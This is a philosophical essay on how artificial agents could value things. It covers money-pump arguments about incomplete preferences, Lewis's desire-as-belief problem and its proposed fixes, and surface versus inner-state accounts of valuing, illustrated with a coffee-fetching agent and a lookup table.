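1. She can pay $20 to keep the full professorship.
2. If she refuses, she can swap it for the associate post.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap it for the assistant post.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps the full professorship without paying. But she knows that she would accept the third offer, because she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. So at the second offer she is choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate one. At the first, she is choosing between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. She pays as long as she would give up $20 to have the full professorship rather than the associate post.

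The dean can exploit her because her preferences are circular. Lorini's rule can't produce circular preferences, so Mary is safe from this money pump. Other money pumps might still work on her, depending on what she does when she has no preference.

### Are incomplete preferences irrational?

Suppose Mary also values keeping her money and has a printed invitation for Ann. A printer offers to swap it for an invitation for Bob at no charge. If she accepts, he will offer to swap it back for $20. She doesn't prefer inviting Ann alone to inviting Bob alone, so she may accept the first offer. She also doesn't prefer inviting Bob alone to inviting Ann alone and losing $20, because each option satisfies a value that the other doesn't, so she may accept the second. She then has an invitation for Ann again and $20 less.

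This pump does not force Mary to lose money, since she could refuse either offer without acting against her preferences. Thornley proposes a policy that would protect her, under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. Mary turned down Ann's invitation when it was free, so she won't now pay $20 for it. She keeps Bob's invitation, which she doesn't consider worse than what she started with. Thornley argues that the policy makes an agent immune to all money pumps that exploit gaps. He also shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and can predict its own later choices.

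Gustafsson thinks that rational preferences must be complete, and that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open. Once Mary has Bob's invitation, the free invitation for Ann is gone and is as irrelevant as any other sunk cost. Paying the $20 would therefore not be irrational. Since Mary can foresee this, she should refuse the first exchange as a precaution.

He then constructs a pump for agents who take such precautions. In a version for Mary, she again starts with Ann's invitation, and the printer stops as soon as she accepts an offer:

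1. She can pay $20 to keep Ann's invitation.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $40 to keep it.
3. If she refuses again, she can exchange it for Bob's at no charge.
4. If she refuses once more, she can pay $20 for Bob's or keep Ann's for nothing.

At the fourth stage she might pay for Bob's invitation, since she prefers neither option. To avoid that, she would take Bob's for free at the third. At the second stage, she would therefore be choosing between Ann minus $40 and Bob, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could cost her $40 and could not lead to anything she prefers to Ann minus $20. So she pays $20 at once, although she could have refused every offer and kept Ann's invitation for free.

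Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. Mary will not pay $40 for Ann's invitation after refusing to pay $20 for it, and she will not pay for Bob's invitation after turning it down when it was free. She can therefore safely refuse the first offer.

The dispute is about whether a rational agent may take account of options it has given up. Gustafsson's strongest point is that it is hard to see what would be irrational about ignoring them. But even if Mary may ignore them, it doesn't follow that she must. Her preferences permit both of the options she still has, so she can use her memory to choose between them without going against anything she prefers. Unlike Gustafsson, Thornley is asking whether we should expect advanced artificial agents to have complete preferences. A programmer can build an agent that always follows the policy, even if another agent could rationally do without it. The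 money pumps therefore give little reason to think that an artificial host with gaps in its preferences like Mary's would have to fill them or lose money.

An intention could work much like the policy. If Mary had decided on Ann and kept to her decision unless she came to prefer something else, she would have refused every offer. Gustafsson accepts that requiring agents to stick to plans in this way would block his argument for completeness, but he sees nothing irrational in abandoning a plan for an option one likes no less.

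An agent with such a policy can have a real gap in its preferences even if it behaves as if they were complete. An observer who saw Mary exchange Ann's invitation for Bob's and then stop could suppose that she ranked Bob's at least as high all along. But if she had started with Bob's invitation, she could just as well have exchanged it for Ann's. Only a tie would fit both cases, and the live music would have broken a tie. To distinguish a gap from a tie, the observer would have to see choices involving small improvements. A similar caution applies to the utilities that researchers fit to a language model's choices.

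Insensitivity to small changes reveals incomplete preferences only under certain conditions, which van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly in *Small amendment arguments*. They conclude that such arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

### Ranking values strictly and weighing them

An artificial host could avoid gaps by ranking its values strictly and using the lower ones only to break ties, like the coffee agent. Suppose it puts avoiding an awkward meeting first, inviting Ann second and inviting Bob third. A second host weighs the same values, giving them 4, 2 and 1 and adding up the weights of those that an option satisfies. The two hosts agree about every option:

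| Option | Place in the strict ranking | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | First | 6 |
| Bob alone | Second | 5 |
| Neither | Third | 4 |
| Both | Fourth | 3 |

The two hosts can disagree once there is risk. Suppose the house is large enough that Ann and Bob might both come without meeting. Inviting both scores 7 if they don't meet, because all three values are satisfied, and 3 if they do. The host that weighs its values will invite both if the chance that they don't meet is above three quarters, because the expected score is then higher than the 6 for inviting Ann alone. The strict host, if it compares the chances of avoiding a meeting before anything else, will invite Ann alone even if the chance of a meeting is one in a million.

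The strict host's preferences are complete and transitive, but they violate continuity. It prefers having both friends there without a meeting to having Ann alone, and having Ann alone to an awkward meeting. Continuity requires the host to prefer some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes to having Ann alone, but it prefers no such gamble. So no utility function can represent how it chooses between risky options. But the dean would find the host hard to exploit. Gustafsson offers money pumps for the other three conditions, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

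Under a strict ranking, a host who puts a pleasant evening first would refuse even a one-in-a-million risk of an awkward conversation, which is a strange way to value one. Refusing such small risks might make more sense for an agent that puts not killing anyone first, though even people who hold that value accept a small risk of killing someone when they drive. A strict ranking also forces the host to put one friend above the other, which misrepresents Mary, who thinks it would be unfair to exclude either. Weights let the two invitations count equally, but something else then has to break the tie.

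A weight can also set a minimum standard rather than contribute to a total. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, describe an agent that accepts a state of affairs only if its score on each value is at least the weight the agent gives that value. An agent that cares little about taste will drink bad coffee, while one that cares a lot will send it back. Greater weights make the agent harder to satisfy, and a high score on one value can't compensate for a low score on another. If Mary had even modest standards for how she treats each friend and for the comfort of her guests, she would reject all four of her options. She would then have a reason to look for a fifth, such as inviting Ann to the party and Bob to dinner the week after.

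## An agent whose valuing is a belief about what is good

Designers who wanted the coffee agent to value good coffee could try storing its values as beliefs. The agent would have beliefs of the form "A is good", where A is something that might happen, and these beliefs would set its desires. The more confident it was that A was good, the more it would desire A. The agent would not need a separate store of valuings, and it could correct its values as it corrects its other beliefs. If it learned that the shop had switched to cheaper beans, it would become less confident that going there was good, and its desire to go would weaken.

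Lewis argued that no rational agent could work like this. In *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996), he tried to prove that the design conflicts with standard decision theory. He was writing about people rather than programs. Followers of Hume hold that beliefs and desires are separate states, so no belief rationally requires a particular desire. Their opponents may reply that believing something to be good requires desiring it, and Lewis expressed this reply as an equation.

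### Degrees of belief and degrees of desire

Decision theorists measure the strength of a belief as a probability from 0 to 1. When an agent learns some evidence E, it rules out every possibility in which E is false and scales up the others in proportion, so that they add up to 1 again. This is called conditionalization. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, explains it with an image from Bas van Fraassen. Each point on a table is a way the world might be, and mud covers the table, thickest where the agent's probability is highest. To learn E, the agent wipes away all the mud outside the region where E is true. The new probability of X is X's share of the mud that is left:

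P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E)

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a matching measure of desire. The desirability of A is the average value of the different ways in which A could come true, with each way weighted by its probability given A:

V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A and Sᵢ)

Suppose a good cup of coffee is worth 1 to the agent and a bad cup is worth 0, and the agent thinks it has an 80% chance of a good cup if it goes to the shop. The desirability of going is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.8. Philosophers often call this number the news value of going, because it measures how much the agent would welcome the news that it will go.

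Collins distinguishes several ways of equating a degree of desire with a belief about goodness. In the simplest, desiring A to degree 0.8 is being certain that A's goodness is 0.8. But suppose the agent thinks A's goodness is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. It then desires A to the average degree, 0.5, so it would have to be certain that A's goodness is 0.5, which it has ruled out. Only an agent with no doubts about what is good could satisfy this version.

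Lewis's main version allows for doubt by using the agent's degree of belief. If G is the proposition that A is good, then:

V(A) = P(G)

### Deriving the contradiction

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets out Lewis's simpler 1996 argument, which assumes that the equation holds for every rational agent, both before and after the agent learns something.

1. The desirability of A depends on the value of each specific possibility and on the probabilities given A. Learning A does not change the probabilities given A. So if the values stay the same, A is as desirable after the agent learns A as it was before.
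2. By the equation, A's desirability is P(G) before the agent learns A and P(G | A) afterwards.
3. Therefore P(G) = P(G | A), which means that G is independent of A. Finding out that A is true tells the agent nothing about whether A is good.
4. The equation has to survive any further evidence, so G must remain independent of A whatever the agent learns.

The last requirement cannot be met. Suppose the agent has ordered a coffee from a shop trying out a new blend. Let A be that the agent's cup contains the new blend, and let G be that it would be good if the cup contained the new blend. At first, the agent gives each combination of A and G a probability of 1/4. Then an honest barista says, "If the new blend is no good, you've got it." This is equivalent to "A or G", since it rules out only the case in which the new blend is bad and the agent has something else. Finally, the agent reads the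 label on the cup and learns A.

| | At first | After learning "A or G" | After also learning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and G | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A but not G | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| G but not A | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability of G** | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1/2** |

The equation gives A a desirability of 2/3 after the barista's remark, and then 1/2 once the agent reads the label. But according to the first step of the argument, reading the label should not have changed A's desirability.

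Jeffrey's formula shows that the barista's remark should not change the desirability of A. If the new blend is worth 1 when it is good and 0 when it is bad, the desirability of A starts at 1/2. It stays there because the remark doesn't rule out any possibility in which the agent has the new blend, and in those possibilities the blend is still equally likely to be good or bad. The remark makes the agent more confident that the new blend is good, but only by ruling out a case in which the agent has a different coffee.

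Treating the equation as an approximation doesn't save it, because the gap between the two sides can be large, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief*. For example, if A and G are independent and each has a probability of 1/100, learning "A or G" raises the probability of G to just over 1/2, while the probability of G given A stays at 1/100. The equation can hold in some trivial cases, which Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) summarised in the title *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*. Roughly, the agent must either have no relevant doubts or find everything equally desirable.

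The derivation also doesn't depend on what "good" means. If G were "my user would approve of A", the probabilities would be the same. So an assistant like SAM could not always desire things exactly as strongly as it believed its user would approve of them.

### Goodness given that A happens

*Defending desire-as-belief* (Price 1989) replaces P(G) with P(G | A), the probability that A is good given that A happens. In the coffee example, this probability is 1/2 throughout, which matches the desirability. The change also accounts for the barista's remark. If the shop gives this customer the new blend whenever it is bad, then getting the blend is evidence that it is bad, and the agent should welcome getting it less than its general opinion of the blend would suggest.

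This equation is consistent with decision theory, but the belief that A is good no longer determines by itself how much the agent desires A. The agent can believe to degree 2/3 that the new blend is good and desire it only to degree 1/2. To work out the desire, it must also know how its confidence would change if it learned that it had the blend.

Neither Lewis's equation nor Price's distinguishes how confident an agent is that something is good from how good it is. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject all versions of the thesis that allow only two levels of goodness. In a 2015 draft of the paper, they imagine someone who is out sailing when two friends fall overboard. She is almost certain that it would be good to save the first, so the equation gives saving him a desirability close to 1. Saving both would be about twice as desirable, but no probability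 can exceed 1. If six friends fell in, her confidence that saving a particular one would be good could be no higher than one in six.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this problem by equating desire with expected goodness. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i, then:

V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A)

Suppose the agent believes that going to the shop would lead to an outcome with a goodness of 10 with probability 0.5, 6 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.2. The desirability of going is its expected goodness, which is 5 + 1.8 + 0, or 6.8. This follows from Jeffrey's formula once we group the possibilities by how good they are, so it can't conflict with decision theory. Broome thinks both Humeans and their opponents should accept it. They can agree that desire should match expected goodness but disagree about whether people's desires are ultimately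 what make an outcome good.

Williams notes a limitation of Broome's equation, which is that only beliefs about the goodness of complete outcomes need to motivate the agent, while we might also want the belief that giving some money to charity is good to motivate it. A program with this limitation could not derive a desire to go to the shop directly from a stored belief that "going to the shop is good", because it would have to consider what might happen there. This matters little for an agent that already plans by predicting the results of its actions, and the limitation allows beliefs about goodness to set all its other desires.

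### Supposing A instead of learning it

The barista's remark caused trouble because having the new blend was evidence that the blend was bad. If the agent could choose the blend, its choice would not make the coffee worse. Causal decision theorists therefore evaluate an action by what it would cause, rather than by what it is evidence for.

Collins uses this idea to defend Lewis's equation. He proposes that the agent work out how desirable A is by supposing that A is true through a method called imaging. Imaging moves the probability of each possibility where A is false to the nearest possibility where A is true, instead of discarding it. After the barista's remark, the agent gives a probability of 1/3 to the new blend being good but not in its cup. When it supposes that it has the new blend, this 1/3 moves to the possibility that the blend is good and in its cup. The probability of a good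 cup under that supposition is 2/3, which equals P(G). Collins proves that the equation holds whenever an agent's desirabilities come from a method of this kind.

Lewis had an answer to this. Suppose a useful action is also evidence that a dreadful misfortune you can't prevent awaits you. You should perform the action, but according to Lewis you don't desire to, because performing it would be bad news. He therefore thought causal decision theory measures how much an action is worth choosing, not how much an agent desires it. Collins suspects the everyday concept of desire is too indefinite to settle the matter. A designer can avoid the argument by deciding which of the two quantities the program needs.

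Williams argues that causal decision theory does not easily avoid Lewis's argument. Versions of the theory that use imaging do block it, but Williams thinks imaging is objectionable for other reasons. On other versions, supposing A has the same effect as learning A if the agent knows enough about what depends on its actions, so Lewis's argument can apply again to such agents. Even if Williams is wrong about imaging, it would not help with the friends in the water, because the draft by Stefánsson and Bradley shows that their example also counts against a causal version of the equation.

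### Letting "good" change its meaning

Lewis's proof assumes that "A is good" expresses the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. Hájek and Pettit drop this assumption. According to what G. E. Moore called subjectivism, someone who calls something good expresses the belief that she approves of it. What makes "A is good" true then depends on her attitudes, which may change as her beliefs do. After the barista's remark, "A is good" may express a new proposition with a probability of 1/2, while the proposition it expressed before has a probability of 2/3.

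Lewis thought this was too easy, because there will almost always be some proposition with the required probability, but we have no reason to think it is the proposition that A is good. Hájek and Pettit reply that some established ethical theories imply the right kind of shift. For example, a consequentialist may say that the right action for someone is the one with the most expected goodness by her own probabilities. When she learns something, her probabilities change, and so does the content of her belief that an action is right for her.

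A common objection to subjectivism is that, if it were true, people could not disagree about what is good. If one person said the new blend was good and another denied it, each would only be reporting her own attitude. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people could still have a reason to argue if they assumed their minds worked alike, because a difference in attitude would then be a sign that one of them had gone wrong.

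The proposal has a bigger problem as a design for an agent that values things. If "good coffee is good" means "I approve of good coffee", the belief is true only if the agent already approves of it. The approval would then be the valuing, and the belief would only report it. If designers gave a program the belief without the approval, the belief would be false. The consequentialist's belief about which action is right likewise depends on a prior view of which outcomes are good, so her valuing lies in that view. Hájek and Pettit do show that a shifting proposition can escape the proof, but such a proposition is a poor basis for valuing.

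### Restricting what the agent can learn

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, separate facts from values and keep the meaning of "good" fixed. In their model, each possibility combines a factual state, such as which coffee is in the cup, with an evaluative state, which specifies what is good. If the agent treats the two as independent, factual evidence never changes its beliefs about value, and Lewis's equation still holds for factual propositions. "A or G" mixes fact and value, so they do not allow it as evidence. Williams also doubts that every proposition can be rationally learned.

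This shows that the equation isn't always contradictory, but an agent that is supposed to correct its values would be badly limited if facts never bore on what is good. The coffee agent could discover that a coffee is bitter, or that its user grimaced after a sip, without becoming any less confident that serving it was good. Much ordinary evidence is also mixed, as the barista's remark was. Bradley and List allow that facts and values may be correlated. They think that where they are, we have less reason to accept the first step of Lewis's argument, because learning A might well change how the agent evaluates A.

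Stefánsson and Bradley reject that step. Jeffrey gave a fixed desirability, usually zero, to anything the agent already takes for granted, because it is no longer news. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day will not be excited to hear that she will. Once the agent knows that it has the new blend, the desirability of having the blend rises or falls to that fixed value.

In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz argues that this dispute is only about where to put the zero on the scale. In his example, two independent things are worth $5 each to someone. If she already has one, she would pay only $5 for the other, but having both is still worth $10 to her. We can keep the original scale, on which learning that A is true leaves A's desirability unchanged, or move the zero each time she learns something. He compares this to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

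Moving the zero does not give a version of Lewis's equation that suits valuing. If the neutral point were 1/2, an agent that learned something had happened would have to become exactly 50% confident that the event was good. It would be as confident that spilling an excellent coffee was good as that getting one was. Stefánsson and Bradley avoid such results by allowing several levels of goodness and letting the contents of propositions about goodness change as the agent learns. They can also say that the agent's ranking of possible worlds stays the same. But a measure that returns to neutral once the agent has its coffee behaves like a desire, not like the office worker's lasting liking for the kitchen coffee.

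### Programs with yes-or-no beliefs

Many belief-desire-intention programs have no degrees of belief, but they could follow the rule "desire A if and only if you believe that A is good". Lewis's numerical argument doesn't apply to this rule, but Stefánsson and Bradley note that Collins proved a similar result for yes-or-no beliefs in *Belief, Desire, and Revision* (1988), given plausible constraints on how an agent revises those beliefs.

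The rule can go wrong if the barista instead says, "I'd only give you the new blend if it was good." The program can then rule out getting a bad cup of the new blend. It still doesn't believe that the blend is good, because the blend might be bad, in which case the program would get something else. So under the rule the program doesn't desire the new blend, even though the blend is good in every remaining possibility where the program gets it. The program would start to desire the new blend only when it learned that it already had it.

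The program would keep running, because nothing in it checks its desires against decision theory, but it would fail to pursue something it had every reason to want. Its designers could fix this with a yes-or-no counterpart of Price's equation, under which the program desires A if it would believe that A is good after learning that A is true.

*A possibility theory-based approach to desire change* gives another reason to treat yes-or-no beliefs and desires differently. Someone can believe that the kitchen has tea or coffee without believing that it has tea or believing that it has coffee. But endorsing "tea or coffee" as a desire arguably means desiring both. This is a good reason not to store desires as ordinary factual beliefs, but a desire for tea could still be the belief that tea is good, since that belief is about tea's value rather than whether the kitchen has any.

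Without degrees, a program also lacks information it needs to choose. The computer scientist Wellman and his colleagues objected that the all-or-nothing goals common in artificial intelligence can't express how far an outcome satisfies them. Suppose one shop makes good coffee nine times out of ten and another six times out of ten. A program that believes whatever is more likely than not will believe that both shops make good coffee and have no reason to choose the better one. It would also hold the same belief, "this is good", about making coffee and about calling an ambulance. To rank such options, it needs to represent how good each is and how likely each is to succeed.

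### Valuing as a belief after Lewis's argument

Lewis's argument is about desire. It shows that the strength of an agent's desire for something can't equal its confidence in a fixed proposition about goodness, if the two must stay equal under every kind of evidence. It does not show that valuing can't be a belief, or that beliefs about what is good can't influence desires. Smith treats valuing as a belief about what one would want if fully rational, without claiming that the belief is as strong as the desire.

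The unwilling addict violates Lewis's equation, because he strongly desires a drug that he may be certain is not good. An account on which he values sobriety because he believes it is good must allow his desires to differ from his beliefs about what is good, so Lewis's result does not threaten it.

Broome's equation shows how to build an agent of this kind. The agent would store beliefs about how good various outcomes are and calculate its desires from them. If it assigned less goodness to good coffee, it might go to the kitchen instead of the shop, so these beliefs would ground its actions. They would also be distinct from its desires, because it could believe that good coffee was good without desiring to go and get any.

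But labelling a number "goodness" doesn't make it a belief about goodness. If designers set good coffee at 10 and no evidence could change that number, it would work the same way as the coffee agent's fixed ordering. A belief can be mistaken, so there must be something that would make the 10 wrong. For a program that serves a user, this could be the user's tastes, but then the program's belief would be about what the user values, as SAM's was. For the valuing to be its own, the program would have to treat some experiences or arguments as evidence about whether good coffee really is good, and revise the number in response.

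## The depressed partner and whether valuing is an inner state

An agent might still believe that something is good after the belief has stopped affecting what it does. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, describe a man called Barak who seems to be in this position. For years he is a good partner to Abby. He works at resolving tensions, responds to the ups and downs in her life, and takes her needs seriously when he makes decisions. Then he has trouble at work, loses touch with his closest friends and develops health problems. He starts to forget what Abby needs, her news affects him less, and he sometimes lacks the strength to work through a disagreement. When they talk about it, he tells her that he still values their partnership.

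Later he becomes severely depressed. He no longer makes an effort with Abby, reacts little to what happens to her, and has no energy to give her needs special weight. But if asked, he would sincerely say he values the partnership.

### Two accounts of Barak

Jahn and Beck find it understandable to think that Barak still values his partnership, and equally understandable to think that he no longer does. They trace the two reactions to different accounts of valuing:

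- **The surface account:** to value something is to have the dispositions characteristic of valuing it, to a sufficient degree.
- **The layer account:** to value something is to have a particular mental state that represents it as valuable.

A disposition is a tendency that shows itself under certain conditions, as sugar's solubility does in water. Jahn and Beck list three kinds that usually go with valuing. Someone who values a partnership is willing to compromise her career for it (behavioural), is vulnerable to her partner's ups and downs (emotional), and gives her partner's needs special weight when deciding what to do (deliberative). She can value the partnership without having all of these dispositions perfectly, but not if she has too few of them or has them too weakly, and perhaps not if she lacks one kind entirely.

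Defenders of the layer account can agree that these dispositions matter but regard them as effects of valuing. The inner state normally helps cause the dispositions, so they are evidence of it, as a fever is evidence of an infection. The state could be like a belief, as in Smith's theory, or like a desire, as in Lewis's.

| Stage | Surface account | Layer account |
|---|---|---|
| Before his troubles | He values the partnership, because he has the dispositions | He values it, and the dispositions are evidence of this |
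| When he talks to Abby | Unclear, because he has lost some of the dispositions | He very probably values it |
| During his depression | He does not value it | He may well value it, because he sincerely says so |

In the last stage, the layer account's verdict depends on Barak's word that he still values the partnership. Jahn and Beck point out that many philosophers accept a sincere "I believe that p" as sufficient evidence that the speaker believes p. Barak's word seems to be weaker evidence. He might be remembering that he used to value the partnership, or be unable to face the thought that he has stopped. The man in Watson's example, who still calls divorce wicked but sees no justification for staying married, could be just as sincere.

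### Does depression only mask the dispositions?

A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it doesn't break when dropped. Philosophers say that the packing masks its fragility. If a drug cured Barak's depression and all his old concern for Abby came back, it would be plausible that he had the dispositions all along and that depression had masked them. If so, he would count as valuing the partnership on the surface account too, and his case would not distinguish the two accounts.

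Jahn and Beck reply with a simple definition, on which someone has a disposition only if he would, or probably would, respond in the relevant way whenever the relevant conditions hold. They can then distinguish a disposition to give weight to Abby's needs from a disposition to give weight to them while not depressed. Barak has lost the first, which they consider essential to valuing.

They admit that a defender of the surface account could choose the latter, and respond by changing the example. Suppose Barak is so worn down by life that he has few of the dispositions left, but he isn't clinically depressed and still says that he values the partnership.

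This does not end the dispute, because the objector can now say that Barak is disposed to give weight to Abby's needs when he is not worn down. Conditions of this kind could be used to defend almost any claim that someone values something. A man who neglects his partner because she bores him would presumably pay attention to her needs when he is not bored, but it would be odd to conclude that he values the partnership.

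A defender of the surface account therefore needs a way to distinguish what masks valuing from what ends it. Depression often dulls a person's response to nearly everything, including friends, work and food, so Barak's neglect of Abby need not be about her, whereas the bored man's neglect is about his partner. This is a sensible reason to treat the two men differently, but it relies on the causes of their behaviour, and the surface account was supposed to define valuing without referring to causes.

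### The coffee agent and a lookup table

Barak may have the inner state without the usual pattern of behaviour. A program can have the pattern without the state. The coffee agent can meet only eight situations, because Ann is either in or out, a staff card is either available or not, and the agent either has money or doesn't. If it ranks quality first, it makes these choices:

| Situation | Number of cases | Choice |
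|---|---|---|
| It has money | 4 | Shop |
| It has no money and Ann is in | 2 | Ann's office |
| It has no money, Ann is out and a card is available | 1 | Kitchen |
| It has no money, Ann is out and no card is available | 1 | No coffee |

Suppose a programmer lists the eight situations in a table, writes the coffee agent's choice next to each, and deletes the annotations and the ordering. The new program looks up its situation and goes to the place listed beside it, so it always makes the same choice as the coffee agent.

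On the layer account, the table does not value good coffee, because it contains only situations and places and does not represent good coffee as valuable. The coffee agent has a better claim to valuing it, since it grades the shop's coffee as very good and ranks quality first. One could still object that this represents good coffee only as better than other coffee. The designers could answer this by adding an annotation that marks good coffee as worth having and making the agent choose by it. The agent would then satisfy the layer account as Jahn and Beck word it, if the annotation counts as a mental representation.

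On the surface account, we have to compare the two programs' dispositions:

- **Behavioural:** These are the same. Both programs will travel further and pay more for better coffee.
- **Emotional:** Neither program has any. The programmer could make the table print "What a shame" whenever it leads to the kitchen, but printing a complaint is not being disappointed.
- **Deliberative:** The coffee agent compares its options and gives priority to quality. The table makes no comparison.

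A "surface" disposition is therefore not always visible from outside. Jahn and Beck let readers who dislike the word "disposition" speak instead of patterns in acting, thinking and feeling, and someone who recorded only the programs' choices would miss the patterns in thinking and feeling.

The table fails on the surface account because it has only behavioural dispositions. The coffee agent probably fails too, since Jahn and Beck suggest that having no emotional dispositions could be enough to show that an agent does not value something. So the coffee agent qualifies more easily on the inner-state account. One person might say that it values good coffee because the annotation controls its choices, while another might deny this because it has no feelings. They may agree about the program but be using different accounts of valuing.

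The programs also differ in what it takes to change their choices. The designers could make the coffee agent rank cost first and quality second with one change to its ordering, and it would then choose differently in three of the eight situations. To get the same result from the table, they would have to change three separate entries. If they changed only one, no ranking of the three places would fit its choices. The table has no single part that a designer could alter to change what it values.

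### What "it values good coffee" claims about the inside

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much someone claims about a system's inner workings by attributing a mental state to it. They have mostly discussed beliefs and goals, but their views also apply to valuing.

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. His simplest example, chosen partly as a provocation, is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. The thermostat doesn't need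 to contain sentences expressing these beliefs or understand the concept of "too cold".

McCarthy nevertheless prefers to define mental qualities by a machine's internal state rather than its behaviour, because one quality can stop another from having any effect. For example, he might think someone is thick-headed but be too polite to say so. He would even say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after somebody has cut its wires to the furnace, because describing it that way might help whoever has to repair it. Barak could be like this thermostat, though the comparison would be closer if something in him still registered how Abby was doing, as the disconnected thermostat still responds to the temperature.

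He also proposes to judge a machine's beliefs and goals as a set. A good set is as consistent as possible, changes sensibly as the machine receives information, and makes the machine's behaviour fairly rational. It also contains no more than it needs to, which is why we shouldn't ascribe beliefs to a stone.

Allen Newell took a more external view in his 1982 paper on what he called the knowledge level. According to Boer and Sileno, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, he ascribed knowledge and goals to an agent to explain its behaviour, and kept them separate from the mechanisms that produce that behaviour. He linked knowledge to goals through a principle of rationality, which is roughly that an agent uses its knowledge to pursue its goals. The coffee agent and the table would therefore have the same description at the knowledge level. Boer and Sileno think this approach works best where an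 agent's goals are easy to identify, as in chess, and is too simple where goals keep changing.

Dennett's intentional stance is also a way of predicting behaviour without examining the mechanism. Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in detail is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Since the stance ascribes the desires a system ought to have, an observer needs a special story to justify ascribing a strange or harmful one. On this view, to say that an agent values good coffee is to say that its behaviour fits a rational pattern, whatever produces that pattern.

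Eric Schwitzgebel defends a view of belief that closely resembles the surface account. He holds that believing something means matching a stereotype, a set of typical dispositions to act, think and feel. Jahn and Beck illustrate this view with a teacher who says that boys and girls can be equally good at maths, but consistently overestimates the boys and underestimates the girls. She has some of these dispositions and lacks others, so there is no clear answer to whether she believes what she says. Barak would be a similar case when he talks with Abby.

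Representationalists think that believing something means having a representation of it stored inside. According to Dennett, Jerry Fodor argued that the pattern people see in one another's behaviour must also exist as structures in the brain, written in a language of thought. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who defended representationalism in 2018, explain the teacher's case by attributing two conflicting beliefs to her. One is available when she deliberates and controls what she says, while the other controls how she treats her pupils. As Jahn and Beck note, this explains more than Schwitzgebel's view does, but it is also riskier, because it is wrong if the teacher does not have two such systems. A representationalist could likewise say that Barak still has a state that represents his partnership as valuable, but that his depression has cut it off from the systems that control his behaviour.

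The table applies each view to the claim that an agent values good coffee.

| View | What the claim implies about the inside | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Some state of the agent fits the description, though it need not be a sentence | A simpler set of beliefs and goals accounts equally well for its states and behaviour |
| Newell | Only that some mechanism produces the behaviour | The agent knows how to get good coffee, is able to, and keeps choosing bad coffee without any other goal that explains it |
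| Dennett | Only that some mechanism produces the pattern | Predictions based on the claim fail, or only far-fetched excuses can save it |
| Schwitzgebel | The agent is disposed to think and feel, as well as act, in certain ways | The agent lacks too many of these dispositions, for example because it never minds bad coffee |
| Fodor, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | The agent has a stored representation of good coffee as valuable | An inspection finds no such representation, or one that plays no part in its choices |

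Reading the lookup table's code would refute the claim for a representationalist, but not for Newell or Dennett. McCarthy's position is less clear. The table goes through internal states as it runs, and a clever enough description might match them to beliefs and goals. But McCarthy also points out that building a mental quality into a program is one of several ways to get the behaviour a designer wants. If so, we cannot conclude from the behaviour alone that the program has the quality.

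### Does the intentional stance make valuing too cheap?

Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the philosopher John Searle's story of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed three, and Searle called the claim his favourite exaggeration on behalf of the computer. Dennett extends the intentional stance to clams, to apple trees, which he describes as cautious about concluding that it is spring, and to lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground. If useful prediction is enough for valuing, lightning might also count as valuing short routes.

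Dennett's later work suggests the reply that an observer can't find just any pattern he likes. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses pictures made of 900 black or white dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produces black bars, but it also makes random errors. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer, unless there are so many errors that the list cancels the saving. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

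He argues that beliefs and desires are real in this sense because they let people predict behaviour that they could never predict by following every event in the brain. By contrast, the patterns that astrologers claim to see in human affairs have not let anyone predict events well enough to get rich by betting on them.

By this standard, the lookup table's choices have a real pattern. It would be easier to see with ten sources of coffee, each either available or not. The table would need 1,024 rows, but an observer could predict every choice from a ranking of the ten sources. The pattern is as real in the table's choices as in the coffee agent's, because the choices are the same.

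This answers the objection that ascribing valuing to an agent is arbitrary, but not the objection that it is too easy. The thermostat's behaviour also has a pattern, which we can describe by saying that it turns on the heat below a certain temperature. Adding that it wants the room to be warm makes the description no shorter. A test for valuing has to check whether talk of valuing captures something that a simpler description would miss.

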